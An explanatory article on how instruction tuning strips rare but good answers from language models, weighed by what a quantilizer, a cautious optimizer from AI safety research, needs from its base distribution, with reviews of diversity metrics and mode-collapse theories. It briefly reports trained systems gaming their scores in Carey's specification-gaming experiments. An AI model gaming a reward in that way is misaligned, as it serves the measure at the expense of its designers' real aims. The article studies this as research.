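# Loss of novel and rare high-quality outputs after instruction tuning

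## What a quantilizer needs from a language model, and how diversity is measured

A language model is first trained to predict what text comes next, so it may respond to a question with an answer, four more questions, or the rest of a forum thread. Instruction tuning trains it further to answer requests, using examples of good answers and people's judgments of which answers they prefer. The tuned model is much more useful but also more repetitive. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the best-known tuning method, lists low entropy among the traits of the resulting models, meaning that they put most of their probability on a few answers.

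How much this loss matters depends on which answers tuning removes. Losing errors and off-topic rambling does little harm, but some of the lost answers may have been good and unusual, such as a proof by an odd route or a research idea that few people would have written down. Losing those would matter especially for a quantilizer, a design for a cautious optimizer from AI safety research. A quantilizer looks for good outputs only among those that a trusted source might produce anyway, so it cannot find answers that the source never produces.

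### The quantilizer and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the quantilizer in a 2016 paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. It responds to the worry that an optimizer that always takes the top-scoring option will exploit whatever the score leaves out. MIRI's 2015 post announcing the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

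A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a set of probabilities over actions that its operators have some reason to trust. It ranks the actions by utility and takes them from the top until their total probability under the base distribution reaches a fraction q. It then samples one of these actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Because q is a fraction of the probability rather than of the number of actions, a thousand very unlikely actions at the top of the ranking can count less toward q than one common action below them.

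*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer formally. If D(a) is the base probability of an action a, the quantilizer assigns probability D(a)/q to each action above the cut-off, the remaining probability to the action that straddles it, and zero to each action below it. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer, except that it still chooses only among actions the base distribution could produce.

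The safety argument rests on that division by q. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. So take any cost c(a) that is never negative, including a cost that nobody has thought of, and write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. If q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution.

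Suppose a request has 1,000 equally likely answers, and one has a hidden flaw that would do 1,000 units of harm. Picking an answer at random does 1 unit of harm on average. A quantilizer with q of 1 per cent picks at random from the ten best-scoring answers. If the flawed answer is among them, the expected harm is 100 units, which is exactly the limit. If the flawed answer scores highest, a maximizer picks it every time and does all 1,000 units of harm. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is very likely fine but hard optimization may end up selecting only bad apples. The paper also uses the bound to choose q. An operator who knows the base distribution's average error and has settled on an acceptable risk can divide the error by the risk to get q.

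The guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose the hidden side effects of actions are sometimes disasters and sometimes windfalls. They could average to zero across the base distribution even if the top 1 per cent of actions were all disasters. The quantilizer's expected cost would then exceed the supposed bound of a hundred times the average, which is zero. Carey proves that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, the quantilizer loses its guarantee and only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps one. When costs are never negative, no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee, a result Carey credits to Taylor. If a strategy puts any probability on an action the base distribution would never take, there is no limit on how badly it can do.

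MIRI's post also says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition causes a similar problem in language models, which write an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Quantilizing each token separately would multiply the factors of 1/q. Even with a mild q of one half, the probability of a particular twenty-token sentence could rise about a million-fold. The action therefore has to be the whole answer, with the model's distribution over whole answers as the base.

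So what does a quantilizer need from that distribution? Carey restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that makes it fairly plain. If the hidden costs average k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least

(average utility of the top fraction q) − k/q

A base distribution can fail by having a high average cost, which makes the second term large, or by having little of value in its top fraction, which makes the first term small and the quantilizer safe but useless. The cap on probabilities also applies to good outputs as much as to bad ones. If q is 1 per cent, an output with a base probability of one in a million gets a probability of at most one in ten thousand from the quantilizer.

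Carey's experiments illustrate the first term on a small scale. They used three simulated control tasks in which the score available to the system differed from the designer's real aim. Recordings of people doing the tasks served as the base distribution. Systems that simply maximized the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the real aim. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the recordings only in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward, and only with q at 1 per cent. Carey had expected that win because the top-scoring Hopper recordings really were better performances. In the other two tasks, quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitation. This evidence is thin (three toy environments and a few random seeds), but it fits the formula, in that selecting high-scoring samples helps when they really are better.

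### Why a tuned model is a tempting base distribution

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. MIRI's post suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, but in 2015 nobody had such a distribution for open-ended tasks. Language models now offer several candidates, because each stage of training produces a different distribution.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across a huge amount of mostly human text. The resulting model roughly approximates what people would write in a given context, good and bad alike. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example answers written by people or other models. Preference tuning uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to those judgments and then train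 the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF and its variants as the dominant way of aligning language models with human intent. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgment with a program that can check the answer, which works for mathematics and code. Developers mix and repeat these stages. Here "pretrained model" means a model that has only been through pretraining, and "tuned model" means one that has also been through any of the other stages.

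The pretrained model is closer to Taylor's idea of a human-like base, but it also imitates people who were careless, malicious or talking about something else. The tuned model answers the question and, if its training went well, does harm less often. This lowers the quantilizer's limit on expected harm, which is the base distribution's average harm divided by q. If that average is 2 units for the pretrained model and 0.5 for the tuned one, the limits at q of 1 per cent are 200 and 50. The operator could instead keep the limit at 200 and run the tuned model at q of 0.25 per cent, which is four times as selective.

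That arithmetic covers only harm, not what tuning does to the top of the distribution, which is where a quantilizer gets its usefulness. Tuning may also distort the probabilities. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, pretrained models are often well calibrated (events they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time), but RLHF may destroy this calibration, skewing the distribution towards the likelier answers. A quantilizer uses base probabilities to decide where the top fraction ends, so such a skew changes which outputs it can reach.

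### Diversity, novelty and quality

A quantilizer needs a model that puts probability on good outputs, including uncommon ones. Most research on tuned models has instead measured how much their answers differ. These properties are related but easy to confuse.

Diversity is how much the answers in a set differ from one another. Novelty is how much an answer differs from some reference, such as earlier answers or the training data, and the word means little without a stated reference. A hundred copies of a theorem that nobody had proved before would be novel relative to the mathematical literature but have no diversity, while a hundred different limericks copied from the training data would be diverse but not novel relative to that data. Quality is whether an answer meets a stated standard, and it is independent of both diversity and novelty.

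A model's good mass is the total probability it gives to answers above the bar, and a rare good output is an answer above the bar with a low probability. Suppose 5 per cent of a pretrained model's answers to some request are good, each in a different way, while 90 per cent of a tuned model's answers are good, and these good answers all make the same suggestion. The tuned model has eighteen times the good mass, but any sensible diversity measure will show a fall, and every good idea except one has become rare or has vanished. Whether the tuned model is the better base depends on whether the remaining idea is as good as the best of those that disappeared, which no diversity score can measure.

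Human ratings are not enough on their own either. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) points out that people who rate outputs for quality will not catch a model that plagiarizes its training set. Perplexity, a statistical score of how well a model predicts real human text, does catch this but barely penalizes a model that occasionally produces rubbish. The paper combines the two into one score, based on how often the best possible judge would fail to tell human sentences from machine ones. On that score, making a model's sampling more conservative to raise quality made the model worse overall, because the loss in diversity outweighed the gain in quality. Later researchers have measured this more directly, by counting differences only among answers that pass a quality test (effective semantic diversity) or by checking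 whether at least one of many sampled answers is correct (pass@k).

Measuring diversity also requires specifying which set of answers to compare. Much of the older work on dialogue systems took one reply to each of many prompts and measured diversity across all the replies. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) instead took several replies to one prompt. Results from one approach do not carry over to the other, because a model that gives varied replies to each prompt may still cover few topics over the whole test, as *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) notes. A quantilizer draws many candidate answers to one task at a time, so the relevant measure is diversity across many answers to a single prompt.

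### Measures of wording

The oldest measures of diversity count words. The distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. If two eight-word answers contain ten different words between them, their distinct-1 score is 10/16, or about 0.63.

The plain version penalizes length. Longer texts reuse words, because any language has only so many. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, showed the score falling steeply as texts got longer even when the words came from a fixed distribution, and proposed a correction, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD). In place of the total number of words, EAD divides by the number of different words that one would expect from the same amount of text if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. With N different words,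 C words in total and a vocabulary of size V:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

A writer who picks words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 will use about 95 different words in a 100-word text and about 632 in a 1,000-word text. Distinct-1 drops from 0.95 to 0.63 even though the writer hasn't changed, while EAD stays at about 1. EAD's correction for length matters when comparing pretrained and tuned models whenever one writes longer answers than the other.

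When Liu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the output of ten dialogue systems, EAD followed the ratings more closely than the plain score did. The rank correlation with the ratings (1 would mean identical rankings, 0 no relation) was 0.42 for the plain score and 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and 0.62 and 0.65 on another. However, real words are not equally likely, and EAD still fell with length on text from Twitter, where people shorten what they write to fit a limit.

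No adjustment for length fixes the deeper problem, which is that wording is not meaning. Ask how a town might reduce traffic and consider two answers:

- Charge drivers a fee to enter the centre.
- Make motorists pay when they go downtown.

The two answers share no words, so distinct-1 takes its maximum value of 1, even though they contain only one idea. If the second answer is instead "Pay drivers a fee to avoid the centre," only ten of the sixteen words are distinct and the score drops to 0.63, although the answers now propose two policies. A tuned model might learn a house style and express many ideas in the same phrases, or it might keep rewording a single suggestion.

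### Measures of meaning

Most measures of meaning rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The most common measure, mean pairwise distance, is the average distance between the embeddings of each pair of answers in the set. If the two phrasings of the congestion charge are 0.1 apart, and the pay-to-avoid answer is 0.5 from one and 0.6 from the other, the mean is 0.4.

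*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) showed that the average difference between pairs of answers flattens out as diversity grows. If answers fall evenly into m distinct groups, two random answers differ with probability 1 − 1/m. That gives 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of groups raises the score less than the one before. If a model went from eight groups to four, its score would fall by only 0.125.

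Friedman and Dieng's alternative borrows from ecology, where researchers describe a forest by its "effective number" of species. Fill a table K with the similarity of every pair of the n answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, divide by n, and compute the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them as the shares of n species and take the exponential of their entropy:

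Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all the answers are the same, to n, when no two have anything in common. For the three traffic answers, if the similarity function treats the paraphrases as identical and the other answer as unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. It is slightly below 2 because one of the two ideas appears twice. Doubling the number of equally common groups doubles the score. The score depends on the similarity function, which the user has to supply. If that function is based on word overlap, the Vendi score measures wording again. Friedman and Dieng also tell users to pair the score with a measure of quality.

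The Vendi score is not very sensitive to rare outputs. If 99 of 100 answers are identical and one is completely different, the score is 1.06, barely above the minimum of 1, even though the odd answer may be the one a quantilizer needs. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) generalizes the score to a family with an adjustable "order", written q but unrelated to the quantilizer's q. Lower orders give rare items more weight, so the same hundred answers score about 1.7 at order 0.1. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, which seems the right choice here too, although a score of any order can only reflect answers that turned up in the sample.

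Stasaski and Hearst measured diversity with an inference classifier instead of distances. The classifier is a model trained to predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each contradiction adds 1 to the score, each entailment subtracts 1, and each neutral prediction adds 0. For example, someone asking whether the town should charge drivers might get three replies: "Yes, it should", "It should, definitely" and "No, it shouldn't". The first two replies entail each other, which gives −2. Each of them contradicts the third in both directions, which gives +4, so the total is +2. A variant weights each point by the classifier's confidence in its prediction.

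This works better for conversation, where the interesting differences are often disagreements, than for idea generation. Charging drivers to enter and paying them to stay away are different proposals, but a town could do both, so a classifier may well label the pair "neutral", which leaves the score unchanged. A list of fifty unrelated research ideas could score about zero.

The last approach comes closest to measuring what a user would care about. A person, or more often a trained model, groups the answers so that someone who had seen one answer in a group would get nothing useful from another, and then counts the groups. If five requests for a dinner recipe return three versions of spaghetti with tomato sauce, a lentil curry and an omelette, the count is three. This count is easy to interpret and needs no embedding, but all the difficulty lies in deciding which answers are the same.

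Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, place this kind of count in a wider scheme taken from outside language research. Variety is how many groups there are, balance is how evenly the answers spread across them, and disparity is how different the groups are from one another. If a model produces the curry once in a thousand requests after tuning, down from once in five, it has lost balance but kept its variety. A sample of ten answers would rarely be enough to distinguish it from a model that never produces the curry.

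### How well the measures match human judgment

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, built the test that later work has leaned on. They asked crowd workers to write five replies to a prompt, as different in content as possible. The same workers then chose one of their replies and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the words. This produced pairs of sets with similarly varied wording, only one of which was varied in meaning. A good measure of content should give the first set the higher score. The correlations with the true label were as follows:

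| Measure | Story endings | Dialogue replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings, mean pairwise | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Word counts measure diversity poorly, embeddings do much better, and human raters do best. Human raters are still imperfect, and on dialogue they barely beat the embeddings. In pilot runs, they gave low-quality sets lower diversity scores, so Tevet and Berant had to tell them explicitly to ignore quality. The confidence-weighted version of Stasaski and Hearst's classifier score reached 0.62 on the dialogue replies, but its confidence interval overlaps those of both the embeddings and the human raters.

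In a separate test, Tevet and Berant varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The ranking reversed, and distinct n-grams tracked temperature better than people's ratings did, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91. They concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form rather than its content. Their models were small and old, so the result may not hold for later ones, but it is still a reason to distrust claims about lost or regained diversity that rest on word counts.

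Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, repeated the exercise with newer models and a task in which each sentence has to combine a few given concepts sensibly. They compared 12 measures with the ratings of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which in an earlier check had agreed with trained human annotators on 80.6 per cent of 70 comparisons. On sentences from GPT-4-turbo, another OpenAI model, word-based measures agreed with GPT-4o on about 48 to 64 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. Embedding-based measures agreed on 76 to 81 per cent, with low-order Vendi scores at or near the top. On a second task, in which models explain why a statement makes no sense, the two kinds of measure did about equally well.

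In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues had the models write deliberately nonsensical sentences, which scored higher on the embedding measures of diversity than the sensible ones. For GPT-4-turbo's sentences, the Vendi score of order 1 rose from 2.01 to 2.63. A pretrained model produces more nonsense than a tuned one, so some of any raw diversity gap between them must be nonsense that tuning removed, and a raw score doesn't show how much.

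Su and colleagues ran the broadest check so far, testing 21 embedding-based measures. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed only in variety, only in balance or only in disparity, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct ranking fell by about half on sentences from Wikipedia, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. For general use, they recommend Graph Entropy first, which links the embeddings into a network and computes an entropy from it, and the Vendi score second. Their average correlations on the Wikipedia text were 0.88 and 0.77. No measure responded to only one of the three components. Results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model and reasonable on both with another.

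To measure variety alone, they recommend Chamfer distance, the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest using it with some care in small samples. Four sentences that expressed two ideas twice each got an average Chamfer score of 3.1, while four that expressed one idea three times and another once got 9.5. Both sets contain two ideas, but the first scores lower because every sentence in it has a close paraphrase, and Chamfer distance takes only the nearest neighbour into account.

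The ranking of measures may also not transfer from ten thousand Wikipedia sentences to a few dozen answers to one prompt. Su and colleagues tested only whether measures put collections in the right order, not whether the size of a difference is meaningful. If mean pairwise distance falls from 0.4 to 0.3 after tuning, one can infer at most that the answers have become more alike, not how many ideas were lost or whether any of them were good.

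## What the training objectives do to rare good outputs in theory

Developers specify the objective a model is trained to maximize, so one can work out which answers perfect training would remove. In reinforcement learning, perfect training would instead make rare good outputs more common. If tuned models have lost such outputs, something else must be responsible, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

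### What perfect reward training would do

In RLHF, and in many versions of RLVR, a model earns a reward r(y) for each answer y and pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when this stage began. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. If p₀ is the reference model's distribution and p is the new one, the objective is

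Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

and the distribution that maximizes it is

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*, and that divergence is zero when p is p* and positive otherwise.

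Suppose a model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.899, a common good answer with probability 0.1 and a rare good answer with probability 0.001. The reward is 0 for the ordinary answer and 1 for each good answer, and β is 0.25. Multiplying each probability by exp(reward/β), which is 1 for the ordinary answer and about 54.6 for the good ones, gives weights of 0.899, 5.46 and 0.0546. Dividing by their total, 6.41, gives new probabilities of 14 per cent, 85 per cent and 0.85 per cent. The rare good answer is now about 8.5 times as likely as before.

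The common good answer has grown by the same factor and is still a hundred times as likely as the rare one. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the general rule for any two answers a and b:

log(p*(a)/p*(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the old ratio survives, whatever the value of β.

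Dymetman shows that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p* approaches the old model restricted to its right answers as β shrinks towards zero. The rare good answer's probability would then reach 0.001/0.101, or 0.99 per cent. A quantilizer with correctness as its utility and q at 10.1 per cent would sample from the same distribution, so perfect RLVR would amount to a mild quantilizer.

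### The argument that collapse is built in

GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that this objective leads by construction to mode collapse, where a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer or one kind of answer. They claim that even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would often produce this collapse. The claim holds under either of two conditions.

The first condition is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, makes the better-scoring answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The second condition is equal rewards with very unequal starting probabilities, as with the two good answers above. In that case, lowering β does not increase the rarer answer's share.

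This second kind of collapse is much less alarming because it can happen even as rare good answers become more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The distribution in the example fails that test because the rare answer's probability, though it has risen, is only 0.85 per cent. Diversity scores can mislead in the same way. As β shrinks towards zero, the Vendi score for the three answers (treated as unrelated) falls from about 1.4 to 1.06 because the ordinary answer vanishes, even though the rare good answer becomes almost ten times as likely.

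When rewards are unequal, a weak penalty can eliminate good answers, though not necessarily the rare ones. For a rare answer to become as likely as a common one, its extra reward must equal β (the penalty's weight) times the log of the ratio of their probabilities before training. If the common answer was 100 times as likely, the extra reward must be 1.15 at a β of 0.25, which is more than the whole gap between an ordinary answer and a good one, but only 0.046 at a β of 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two good regions, where the rarer one had the higher reward. By the formula, the rarer region should overtake the other at a β of about 0.13, and it did so between 0.15 and 0.10.

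GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula explains only part of this, because equal rewards should have preserved the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training must have missed the optimum of its own objective. When the researchers gave less likely correct answers a bonus that offset the original ratio, many runs learned to produce both numbers about equally often.

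Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had earlier described preference collapse, in which tuning nearly eliminates a minority preference. By their standard, if 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent another, the model should give the two answers in about those proportions. Without a KL penalty, a perfectly trained model would always give the first. With the penalty and β at 1, the tuned model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives the second answer 99 times as often as the first, the tuned model gives the first only about 1 per cent of the time, although a narrow majority prefers it. A perfect reward model would not help, because the imbalance comes from the reference model. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with related divergences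 does not remove the imbalance.

As evidence, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models very often gave one answer in a pair a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. They suggest this may be because longer strings are almost always less likely. These probabilities are also for exact strings, and a model can phrase one idea in so many ways that the idea may be common even if every wording of it is very rare.

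In both papers, a rare good answer that scores as well as its rivals stays rare relative to them, but the ideal objective does not make it rarer, so any suppression must have another cause.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, which also proposes a prompting method for recovering variety, locate one such cause in the preference data. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this over to model answers, the reward contains a bonus for typical text. Using the pretrained model's log-probability as the measure of typicality, Zhang and colleagues write

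r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p₀(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes likely answers likelier and unlikely ones rarer. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the bias squares the old probabilities. In the worked example, this changes the outcome completely:

| Answer | Before training | Ideal training | Ideal training with biased raters |
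|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 14.0% | 59.7% |
| Common good | 10% | 85.1% | 40.3% |
| Rare good | 0.1% | 0.85% | 0.004% |

The rare good answer is now 25 times less likely than before training. Its biased reward is 1 + 0.25 × log(0.001), or −0.73, which is lower than the ordinary answer's −0.03. A weaker bias would hurt the rare answer less, and in this example training makes that answer more likely if γ is below about 1.42.

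Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. In four other preference datasets, five pretrained models also gave the preferred answer a higher probability more often than chance, by 4 to 12 percentage points. GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of these datasets, so not all of this evidence reflects human preferences.

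A preference for typical text seems real, but its size is hard to estimate. Correctness is only part of quality, and a clear, well-organized answer may be both more typical and more helpful. Zhang and colleagues also estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average equals 0.00285 on the total. That makes γ about 1.03 if β is 0.1, and about 3.9 if β is 0.001. Depending on the penalty, the same measured bias could do almost no harm or eliminate most of the rare answers.

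### Unequal scores for equally good answers

A reward model can also suppress rare good answers without favouring familiar ones. Developers usually fit it so that the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. A 51 to 49 split gives a gap of only 0.04, but at a β of 0.01 this multiplies the odds by about 55, so two answers that started equally likely end up at 98 and 2 per cent. Random errors in the reward model are amplified in the same way. Some rare answers would become more likely by luck, but if there are many good answers and only a few can have the top score, most will become less likely.

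RLVR should avoid both this problem and typicality bias. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that a checker that only marks answers right or wrong gives every correct solution the same reward. If RLVR still suppresses rare correct answers, something else must be the cause.

### Training that falls short of the ideal

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, blame the way training samples answers. The dominant RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of K answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. In a group of 16, a correct answer with a probability of 0.1 appears 1.6 times on average, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a 1.6 per cent chance of appearing at least once. When an answer isn't sampled, training doesn't directly raise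 its probability, which falls as the other correct answers gain.

Lochab and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, the expected log-ratio between the probabilities of a likelier correct answer and a less likely one grows with each update, and grows faster as the gap widens. Once an answer's probability is far below 1/K, it almost never appears in a sample and is unlikely to recover. They confirmed the pattern in a toy experiment with three correct outputs, where probability concentrated on the output that was likeliest at the start, or on an arbitrary one if all three started equally likely. Something similar may have happened in the experiment with 1 and 2, although that one included a KL penalty.

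The analysis by Lochab and colleagues leaves out the KL penalty, which is realistic for some models. Olmo 3, an open model family studied in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), had no KL penalty in its reinforcement learning stage. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse likewise comes from maximizing expected reward, and a KL penalty opposes that pressure but prevents collapse only if developers tune it carefully. A bigger reservation is that the toy experiment treats outputs as separate items. In a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so rewarding one proof may also make similar, rarer proofs more likely.

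Researchers also disagree about whether the KL penalty narrows the output. KL divergence is not symmetric, and the objective above uses reverse KL, which penalizes a model heavily for producing outputs the target distribution lacks but only lightly for leaving out some that it contains. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to this asymmetry. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reasoning applies only when a model is too inflexible to match its target, and that a flexible enough model would reach p* with either forward or reverse KL.

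Dymetman thinks language models in practice are too inflexible in this sense, and gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate distribution closely follows the ideal mix of valid outputs but produces a valid output only 93 per cent of the time. Another produces a valid output 98 per cent of the time but gives the same output 88 per cent of the time. When β is small enough, the second scores higher. Training could therefore remove most of a model's variety to gain a few percentage points of accuracy, if the model can't have both. The numbers are hand-picked, and they don't establish how far a large network falls short of its target.

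### Rejected answers and narrow examples

DPO has the same ideal optimum as RLHF but trains on a fixed set of comparisons. For each pair, it increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, both measured relative to the reference model. Because only the gap counts, the score can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, if both answers start at 10 per cent, cutting the preferred one to 5 per cent and the rejected one to 0.1 per cent improves the score. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on two resulting problems: an imbalance in DPO's gradients that suppresses rejected answers, and "likelihood displacement", in which probability moves to outputs that nobody intended to promote.

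If a rare but excellent answer narrowly loses to another excellent one, DPO treats it much as it would treat nonsense. With only that one comparison, the loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two answers, however wide the gap already is.

Unlike all of these methods, SFT does not protect rare good outputs even in its ideal result. It has no reward and, in its ordinary form, no penalty for diverging from the original model. A model that fits the examples perfectly gives each kind of answer as often as it appears in them. If every example answer about town traffic recommended a congestion charge, a perfectly fitted model would never suggest paying drivers to stay away, however good that idea might be.

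*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) splits a distribution over answers into what to say and how to say it. Developers mainly want SFT to change how a model responds, but it also copies the narrow range of content in the examples. This implies that training on more examples of the same kind should reduce diversity, because the model fits them more closely. When Springer and colleagues tested this on stories, more examples did reduce diversity, and models that fitted the tuning data better also produced less varied stories.

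The sources of the examples should matter too. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3 models tuned on answers from only two teacher models lost more diversity during SFT than those tuned on answers from a wider range of sources. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse and can raise or lower diversity towards the target's level. That result fits the account by Springer and colleagues, since a model that copies its examples will also copy a broad range of content.

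SFT usually comes before RLHF, which then uses the SFT model as its reference. If SFT cuts the probability of a good idea from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, RLHF's KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the lower figure.

### How an experiment could tell the causes apart

A test needs problems with several known good answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* introduces ModeBench, a set of tasks in which a program can check a solution and identify which of the distinct solutions it is, regardless of wording. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines collapse only among the correct answers, so moving probability from wrong answers to right ones does not count as a loss. But its effective number of solutions, like the Vendi score, barely changes when rare items are lost. In the worked example, squaring the old probabilities makes the rare good answer 25 times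 less likely, but the effective number of good answers falls only from 1.06 to 1.00. Tracking the probability of each good answer before and after training would be a better measure.

The theories make different predictions about those probabilities:

| Explanation | Prediction for equally good answers |
|---|---|
| Ideal reward training | Their ratios stay the same at every β |
| Preference for familiar text | Their log-ratios all grow by the same factor, γ, and stop growing if the reward is corrected for typicality |
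| Unequal scores | The losers are those the reward model scored lower, whether or not they were rare |
| Model too inflexible | Fewer of them survive as β falls, even with equal rewards |
| Answers not sampled | Larger groups save more rare answers, and repeated runs may keep different ones |
| DPO | Answers that lost comparisons fall further than equally rare ones outside the data |
| Narrow SFT examples | Their frequencies move towards those in the examples |

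Varying β alone would not show why rare good outputs are lost, because typicality bias, unequal scores and a model too inflexible to represent the ideal mix of outputs would all cause heavier losses as β falls. Running the same test with a right-or-wrong checker would remove typicality bias and unequal scores. Varying the group size at a fixed β would then help to separate poor sampling from an inflexible model.

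## Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning

Showing that tuning causes a loss of variety requires comparing versions of the same model, because models from different companies may have differed from the start. Several teams have done this, and they mostly find a large loss. They disagree about which stage of tuning causes it, which seems to be partly because developers used different data and ran the stages in different orders.

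### SFT against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first careful comparison. Earlier results came from a few narrow settings and relied on counting shared words. Kirk and colleagues took LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, and built three systems for summarizing Reddit posts:

- SFT on about 120,000 posts with their summaries.
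- RLHF, which started from the SFT model and used a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.
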